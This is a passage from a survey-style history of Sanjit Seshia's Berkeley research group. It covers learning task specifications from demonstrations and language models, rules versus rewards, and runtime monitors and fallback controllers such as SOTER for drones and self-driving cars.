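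Seshia and Sastry jointly advised the thesis, which Sadigh completed in 2017 before joining the Stanford faculty. An early Stanford University profile, *Dorsa Sadigh*, lists control theory, formal methods and human-robot interaction as research interests. A more recent Stanford HAI profile, also titled *Dorsa Sadigh*, lists robot learning and human-robot interaction but not formal methods. Stanford University's current profile lists Sadigh as an associate professor of computer science and electrical engineering, on partial leave until the end of May 2027. LLMpeople's directory entry, *Dorsa Sadigh*, also lists a visiting research post at Google DeepMind, but it is a second-hand source.

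### Inferring a rule from demonstrations

Seshia's group had worked on specifications for longer than on rewards. Wenchao Li's 2014 Berkeley thesis was on specification mining, two years before the agenda proposed it for neural networks. Li later joined the faculty of Boston University. Susmit Jha, another former student, moved to the research institute SRI International and worked with Seshia and others on TeLEx, which learns temporal-logic formulas from good examples alone. Without bad examples, a very loose rule such as "speed stays below 1,000 km/h" fits everything, so TeLEx searches for the tightest bounds the examples allow. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations as Probabilistic Automata* (2024) cites TeLEx among earlier work.

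Jha also co-authored *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, 2017), which addresses the harder case in which some demonstrations fail. The method measures how surprising the demonstrations would be if the demonstrator had acted at random. If nearly all of them satisfy a rule that random behaviour usually breaks, the demonstrator was probably trying to follow it, but a rule that random behaviour usually satisfies explains very little about the demonstrations.

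Let p be the share of demonstrations that satisfy a candidate rule, and q the chance that random actions would satisfy it. Compared with random behaviour, the candidate makes each successful demonstration p/q times as likely and each failed one (1 − p)/(1 − q) times as likely. These factors multiply. For ten demonstrations of which nine satisfy the candidate, p is 0.9 and the result depends heavily on q:

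| Chance rate q | Nine successes | One failure | Combined factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | (0.9/0.2)⁹ ≈ 757,000 | 0.1/0.8 = 0.125 | about 94,600 |
| 80 per cent | (0.9/0.8)⁹ ≈ 2.89 | 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 | about 1.44 |

The demonstrations fit both candidates equally well, but the evidence for the first is about 65,000 times stronger. The method also requires p to be at least q, because otherwise a rule that the demonstrator broke more often than chance would score well too.

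A weakness of the formula is that, among rules that the same demonstrations satisfy, the strictest always scores highest because it has the lowest chance rate. "Do exactly what one of these ten demonstrations did" would score higher than any sensible rule, so the engineer has to supply a list of candidates that leaves such rules out.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues tried the method on a robot in a small grid of coloured tiles. The robot started with two rules, to reach a yellow recharging tile and to stay off red lava tiles. Five demonstrations were meant to teach it a third rule, that after stepping on blue water it must visit a brown drying tile before recharging. A simple grammar produced 930 candidate rules. Computing a chance rate is slow, but a stricter rule can't have a higher rate than a looser one, so the program had to compute only 172 of them. It found exactly the right rule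 in about 95 seconds.

This test was small, took place in a toy world, and included the right answer in the list of candidate tasks. Later papers relaxed some of these restrictions. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) used a compact encoding of the robot's possible futures to cut the running time from exponential to polynomial in the length of a demonstration. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021) did not need a ready-made list. Its program tentatively labels sequences of events as successes or failures, choosing labels that make the demonstrations more likely, and then searches for a task that fits the labels. It could identify a task from one or two demonstrations.

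### Combining rules and combining rewards

The main argument for learning rules is that they are safer to combine. If each rule gives 1 for success and 0 for failure, two rules can be combined without any tuning. Requiring both means taking the smaller value, so a robot scores 1 only if it satisfies both rules. Requiring either one means taking the larger value.

Rewards have to be added up, and the sum depends on their scales. Suppose one reward gives a robot 10 points for recharging and another takes away 5 for touching lava. A route to the charger through lava scores 5, which beats the 0 for staying put. A penalty of 15 would keep the robot out of the lava, but if people taught the two rewards separately, nothing guarantees that the scales match.

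Even a single learned reward can fail in this way. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues used inverse reinforcement learning to get a reward for recharging while avoiding lava. The reward worked on the original grid, but after they removed one recharging tile, the highest-scoring route went through the lava. The reward had captured the demonstrator's route through the original grid but not the rule against entering lava.

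Rules also have drawbacks. If two rules conflict, every route scores 0, which leaves the robot without guidance. When chance events can push the robot off course, even the best plan can only maximize the chance of success. Rules also can't express preferences that come in degrees, such as "run as fast as possible". Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues reply that engineers can often restate such a goal as a yes-or-no task, such as "win the race", in which any delay adds to the risk of losing. That works for a race, but a passenger's wish for a slightly smoother ride has no comparable point of success or failure.

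A reward function, by contrast, ranks any two drives but doesn't define which ones are unacceptable, so a verification tool has nothing to check until someone sets a threshold. Rules therefore seem better for safety requirements and rewards for comfort and style, and a real car needs both. With either approach, the engineer still has to decide what people can ask for. Sadigh's program could learn only the weights for five features, and Vazquez-Chanlatte's first program could learn only a rule that was on its list.

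### Filling the gaps with a language model

Vazquez-Chanlatte finished a doctorate under Seshia in 2022 and by 2024 was working at Nissan's Advanced Technology Center in Silicon Valley, while continuing the work on demonstrations with Seshia. *L\*LM* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues, 2024) combines demonstrations with a description in ordinary language.

Their example is again the robot that must dry off before recharging. This time, the person tells it to avoid lava and reach a charger but forgets to mention drying. In the demonstrations, wind blows the robot into the water, and it detours to a drying tile instead of going straight to the charger, which implies the missing rule. Neither the description nor the demonstrations alone were enough to identify the whole task reliably.

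L\*LM expresses the task as a finite automaton, a diagram of states in which each event leads to a next state and some states count as success. An automaton can record that the robot is wet, but a reward that depends only on the current tile can't. To learn from the description, the program finds two of the smallest automata that fit all the examples so far and picks a sequence of tiles that one accepts and the other rejects. It asks a language model whether that sequence is acceptable, adds the answer to the examples and repeats. The search method from 2021 supplies further examples from the demonstrations.

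The language model may answer only "yes", "no" or "unsure". When Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues didn't allow "unsure", the model's reasoning often concluded that the answer was unknown, but it guessed anyway, which put unjustified rules into the automaton. Allowing "unsure" improved the results. After that answer, the program moves on to another question and relies on the demonstrations to fill the gap. Asking the model to write the whole automaton at once produced seemingly random structures, though this was with the language models of early 2024, and newer ones may well do better.

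The result is always a valid automaton that agrees with every example the person gave, whichever model supplies the answers. People can inspect it, combine it with other rules and pass it to a verification tool. The automaton may not be what the person wanted, because a confident wrong answer from the language model becomes part of the specification.

### Partial progress and preferences in Shah's thesis

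Ameesh Shah, a co-author of the 2021 paper, addressed the problem of partial success in a doctoral thesis that Seshia supervised and Sadigh helped to examine. In *Learning to Solve Long-Horizon Tasks with Formal Logic and Structured Feedback*, Shah (2026) begins by observing that a yes-or-no rule gives a robot that completes 99 per cent of a task the same score as one that does nothing. A robot learning by trial and error therefore gets almost no information about how to improve.

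Shah's remedy, CyclER, derives partial credit from the rule itself. Suppose a robot must keep visiting a red, a green and a yellow area and never enter a blue one. The automaton for this task contains every possible round of visits. CyclER compares the robot's behaviour with each round and gives credit for the one on which it got furthest. To include preferences such as efficiency or smoothness, Shah first requires the robot to satisfy the rule with the highest possible probability, and only then optimises for the preferences. This keeps the robot from breaking the rule to take a more efficient or smoother route, which a plain sum of rewards can't ensure.

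Other chapters describe how to divide a task among several robots so that finishing all the parts completes the whole, and how a robot controlled by large pretrained models can learn from its failed attempts. In the second method, one model plans the steps, another carries them out, and the planner receives an assessment of what went wrong. Success rates rose over five attempts.

The thesis also combines the two ways of learning from people. Shah's program learns a yes-or-no specification, and it can ask people either whether an example is acceptable or which of two examples they prefer. One comparison can save a yes-or-no question, assuming that if a person prefers A to B and B is acceptable, A is acceptable too. On seven small automata commonly used as benchmarks, comparisons made little or no difference for the simple ones but saved more yes-or-no questions for the complicated ones. In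 a test on one of the seven, the program needed more questions as the rate of wrong answers rose.

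## Monitors and fallback controllers: Torfah and Desai

Tests before deployment cover only the situations that somebody thought to describe. If the Scenic program doesn't include a mattress falling off a lorry, VerifAI never tests that case and ScenicProver's probabilities don't account for it. The Verified AI agenda therefore also calls for checks while the system runs. In Seshia's group, the doctoral student Ankush Desai worked mainly on runtime assurance, in which a simpler trusted controller takes over when an untrusted one could lead to danger. Hazem Torfah, a postdoc, worked mainly on runtime monitors, programs that signal when a running system breaks its specification or assumptions, or may soon do so.

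### Assumptions a car can check

Engineers who model a car's surroundings may lack only a few numbers, such as the grip of the road, which they can estimate from data. *Introspective Environment Modeling* (Seshia, 2019) addresses two harder cases, in which engineers don't know how the objects around the car will move, or even which objects will be there. For these cases, Seshia proposes introspection, the agenda's principle of deriving checkable assumptions from the car itself.

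In the paper's example, a self-driving car travels at 20 metres per second past a line of five slow cars, any of which could pull out. Seshia takes its braking distance to be 40 metres and its stopping time to be 2 seconds. Lanes are 3 metres wide and cars 2 metres, so cars in the middle of neighbouring lanes are 1 metre apart. A car that drifts sideways at 0.5 metres per second closes that gap in 2 seconds. Seshia therefore assumes that the nearest slow car moves sideways at less than 1 metre per second and the next at less than 0.5. The other three are beyond the braking distance. The self-driving car measures these speeds every few milliseconds, and if the assumption fails, it has to respond, for example by switching to a more cautious mode.

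Seshia calls this manual reasoning tedious, and it is also easy to get wrong. A car that brakes evenly from 20 metres per second over 40 metres takes 4 seconds to stop, not 2, so the safe limits are lower than the paper's.

In 2014, Wenchao Li, Sadigh, Sastry and Seshia published an algorithm that finds such assumptions automatically in small problems. It treats the surroundings as an opponent in a game and maps every way the opponent can force a failure. It then cuts each path to failure at least a chosen number of moves in advance, and the moves it cuts become the ones that must not happen. In one test, a car had to keep another car in sight while a third could block its view. The algorithm produced three forbidden moves, and if any of them occurred, the human driver would still have at least one time step to take over.

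Seshia acknowledges that the algorithm scales poorly, needs a road divided into squares and uses a very simple model of the sensors, but argues that better sensor models should be achievable because there are far fewer types of sensor than types of environment. This argument is convincing for a laser's range and noise, but less so for a neural network that interprets camera images, because the network's mistakes depend on what is in front of the camera.

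### How SOTER decides when to take over

Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *SOTER*, presented a programming framework for robots, which they published at a conference in 2019. It builds on an older design called Simplex, in which a decision module switches between a fast, untrusted controller and a slower, trusted one. In SOTER, the decision module runs every Δ seconds and follows three rules:

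- If the untrusted controller is in charge, compute every state that the robot could reach within 2Δ under any commands at all. If one of them lies outside the safe region, hand over to the trusted controller.
- If the trusted controller is in charge and the robot is well inside the safe region, hand back to the untrusted one.
- Otherwise, change nothing.

The module looks two periods ahead because the next check is one period away, and the trusted controller may then need up to another period to send its first command.

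Suppose a drone has a top speed of 5 metres per second, brakes at 5 metres per second squared and runs a check every 0.1 seconds. At top speed it needs 5²/(2 × 5) = 2.5 metres to stop, so the safe region has to end 2.5 metres from a wall. In two check periods the drone can fly 5 × 0.2 = 1 metre, so the trusted controller must take over 3.5 metres from the wall. With a check every 0.5 seconds, that distance would be 7.5 metres, and the trusted controller, which is slower, would be in charge much more often.

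At lower speeds the drone can go closer, but the module still has to assume the worst command. A drone flying at 2 metres per second that can accelerate and brake at 5 metres per second squared could cover 0.5 metres in the two periods and reach 3 metres per second. It would then need 0.9 metres to stop, so the handover distance is 1.4 metres.

The main addition to Simplex was a rule for handing control back from the fallback controller, which earlier systems had no principled way to do. Control returns only in states from which no command could take the drone out of the safe region within 2Δ. This stops the two controllers from swapping at every check.

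Desai and colleagues proved that a system built this way never leaves the safe region. The proof treats the untrusted controller as a black box and needs only the range of commands it can send, so it can be a neural network. Almost everything else has to be trustworthy:

- From any safe state, the trusted controller must keep the robot safe indefinitely. To get the benefit of handing back, it must also bring the robot well inside the safe region in a finite time.
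- The software that estimates the robot's position must be accurate within known bounds.
- The decision module and the trusted controller must run on schedule.

Programmers can protect each part of a robot's software with its own module and combine the modules' guarantees. The drone in the experiments had modules for planning a route, following it and conserving the battery. The battery module takes the current charge, subtracts the most that the drone could use within 2Δ, and lands the drone if the remainder might not be enough to land from its maximum height.

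### Thirty-four crashes

Desai and colleagues tested SOTER on a drone that patrolled a city. The drone took an average of 10 seconds to fly between four points with only the untrusted controller, which could steer it into obstacles, and 24 seconds with only the trusted one. It took 14 seconds with SOTER switching between them.

They then simulated 104 hours of patrols, covering about 1,505 kilometres. Trusted controllers took over 109 times, each time preventing a possible failure. The untrusted ones were in charge more than 96 per cent of the time. The drone still crashed 34 times, or about once every three hours. In every crash, the decision module had ordered the handover, but the computer did not run the trusted controller in time. If the 34 crashes are separate from the 109 rescues, about one handover in four failed.

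The proof assumes that the programs run on schedule, which an ordinary operating system doesn't guarantee, so the crashes don't contradict it. Desai and colleagues expected a real-time operating system to prevent such crashes but left that for future work. They also ran the software on a real drone, but these figures come from simulation.

The case study had no wind, and all its obstacles were fixed and on the map. SOTER therefore protects a robot from bad decisions but not from bad perception. If a camera network misses a pedestrian, the decision module calculates that the road is clear and leaves the untrusted controller in control. This is a serious limit for cars, since a missed detection preceded the collision in the California track tests. *SOTER on ROS* (2020), which adapts the framework to a widely used robot operating system, includes a plan to combine it with introspective environment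 modelling, so that the robot would also check its assumptions about its surroundings.

Yalcinkaya, Torfah and colleagues (2023) tested ULGEN, SOTER's successor, in five case studies, in simulation and on a real robot. A module can now contain several trusted and several untrusted controllers, each for particular conditions. Modules can now respond to events as well as run on a timetable, and urgent messages, such as a command to start an emergency plan, can take priority.

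### Estimating a risk that the monitor can't see

SOTER's decision module uses a reliable estimate of the robot's state. Torfah mostly studies monitors that must estimate risk from noisy or partial observations. Such a monitor raises an alarm when its estimate exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more dangers but causes more false alarms.

False alarms can outnumber real ones when danger is rare. If 10 situations in every 1,000 are dangerous, a monitor that catches 9 of them and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest produces about 50 false alarms and 9 real ones. How much this matters depends on what the fallback does. A drone that slows down 50 times loses a few minutes, but a car that brakes hard 50 times on a motorway creates new dangers.

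*Learning Monitorable Operational Design Domains for Assured Autonomy*, a 2022 paper by Torfah, Junges, Seshia and others, presents a way to learn monitors that predict when a system is about to leave the conditions in which its machine-learning components are safe to use. In *Active Learning of Runtime Monitors Under Uncertainty*, presented in November 2024 and published in 2025, Junges, Seshia and Torfah used a learning algorithm that makes two kinds of query. It uses membership queries to find out how to classify particular sequences of observations, and equivalence queries to check whether a whole proposed monitor is right. These queries are hard to answer because the same observations can come from a safe situation or a dangerous one. The researchers computed the answers from a probabilistic model of the system and reported accurate monitors in early experiments.

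That approach needs a good model, and engineers often don't have one. Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, learn the model from simulations and give each probability as a range. Suppose a truck drove onto the runway in 1 of 20 simulated landings. An ordinary model would put the chance at 5 per cent, while a model with ranges might put it between 1 and 20 per cent. The monitor would then use whichever value in the range makes the risk highest. More simulations narrow the range, and the program runs them where the risk is most uncertain.

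In a simulation of two robots that had to avoid each other, monitors based on ordinary models underestimated the risk in almost half of the cases, though usually only slightly. Monitors based on ranges almost always overestimated it, but they raised about as many false alarms as an ideal monitor. They sometimes underestimated the risk in a board-game test when Skurka and colleagues withheld some variables from the learner, so their caution depends on knowing which variables matter. On the largest models of an airport, no method came close to the ideal monitor.

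Other monitors are meant for people to read. Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues, including Seshia and Torfah, learn short temporal-logic formulas that predict violations.

### Choosing a controller by the weather

A monitor can also choose among several untrusted controllers before it resorts to the trusted one. One neural network may steer well in rain and another in sunshine, and averaging their outputs dilutes each one's strengths. In *Learning Contextual Runtime Monitors for Safe AI-Based Autonomy* (2026), Luque-Cerpa, Wang and colleagues, including Seshia and Torfah, train a monitor to pick the best controller for the current conditions.

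They describe the conditions as a list of numbers x, covering the weather, the time of day, whether the car is at a junction and how far away other road users are. For each controller c, the monitor learns a list of weights θ and estimates

```
P(violation | c, x)  =  1 / (1 + exp(−θ_c · x))
```

Suppose θ · x is −2 for the controller trained in rain and 0.5 for the one trained in sunshine. Their estimated chances of breaking the specification are 12 and 62 per cent, so the monitor picks the first. If the car's owner tolerates a risk of at most 10 per cent, both are too risky and the trusted controller takes over.

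To learn the weights, the program repeatedly picks the combination of controller and conditions for which its estimate is most uncertain, uses Scenic to run it in the CARLA driving simulator, and records whether the car broke the specification. This is a form of contextual bandit, a method for learning which option works best in which circumstances. Luque-Cerpa and colleagues prove that after T runs, the chosen controller's chance of a violation exceeds the best controller's by at most an amount proportional to log(T)/√T. Going from 1,000 runs to 4,000 cuts this bound by about 40 per cent. The result assumes that the formula above is correct, and it only compares the chosen controller with the best one available, which may itself be dangerous.

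They tested the monitor on staying in lane, with 140 combinations of conditions, and on driving among cars and pedestrians, with 700. Each task had a set of 15 neural-network controllers. After 1,000 training runs, they used 500 simulated drives to compare the monitor with a weighted average of the controllers and with a mixture of experts, a neural network that adjusts the weights to the conditions. A false alarm here means an unnecessary switch to the trusted controller.

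| Controllers | Monitor without the trusted controller | Monitor with the trusted controller |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised, together covering all conditions | About 30 points more safe drives than averaging | Up to 80 per cent safe drives in lane keeping and 70 per cent in traffic |
| Specialised, with gaps in coverage | Slightly behind the mixture of experts in lane keeping, level in traffic | Ahead of the mixture of experts once it may give 5 per cent false alarms |
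| General-purpose, lane keeping | Slightly behind averaging | Slightly ahead of averaging once it may give 10 per cent false alarms |

The middle column is the fairer comparison, because the rival methods had no trusted controller to fall back on. Its results suggest that choosing by context is valuable when the controllers have different strengths and there is one trained for every condition. Otherwise it adds little, although with better-trained general-purpose controllers the monitor did beat both rivals in traffic. Even in the best result for specialised controllers, one drive in five was unsafe, and achieving that meant tolerating many false alarms. A real car would also have to measure the conditions with sensors that can be wrong.

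Choosing the training runs carefully reduced false alarms. In traffic, the bandit-trained monitor raised no false alarms, while a neural-network monitor trained on random runs had a false-alarm rate of about 47 per cent at the same level of safety.

### From Berkeley to Gothenburg, Nijmegen and the cloud

Torfah is now an assistant professor at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, where he leads a group on safe autonomous reasoning. Sebastian Junges works at Radboud University in Nijmegen. *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy* (2021), which they wrote with colleagues, lists Berkeley as the affiliation of both. The 2026 paper on models with ranges has no Berkeley author, but these two former members of the group wrote it with their new colleagues, so it is more a continuation of the Berkeley work than an independent adoption of it. Junges has also worked on monitors with proofs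 of correctness, in *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (2025). Elizabeth Polgreen, another former Berkeley postdoc, went to the University of Edinburgh and works on program synthesis, the automatic construction of programs from specifications.

Desai finished a doctorate in 2019 and went into industry. SOTER included a testing engine that tries the different orders in which a robot's processes can run. The engine was built on P, a programming language that Desai had helped develop. Cloud services need similar tests because their many machines exchange messages in an unpredictable order. At Amazon Web Services, Desai led work on tools for testing and model checking, which systematically explores a system's possible behaviours. Desai moved to the data company Snowflake in 2025. Desai has therefore mostly influenced cloud software, not AI.
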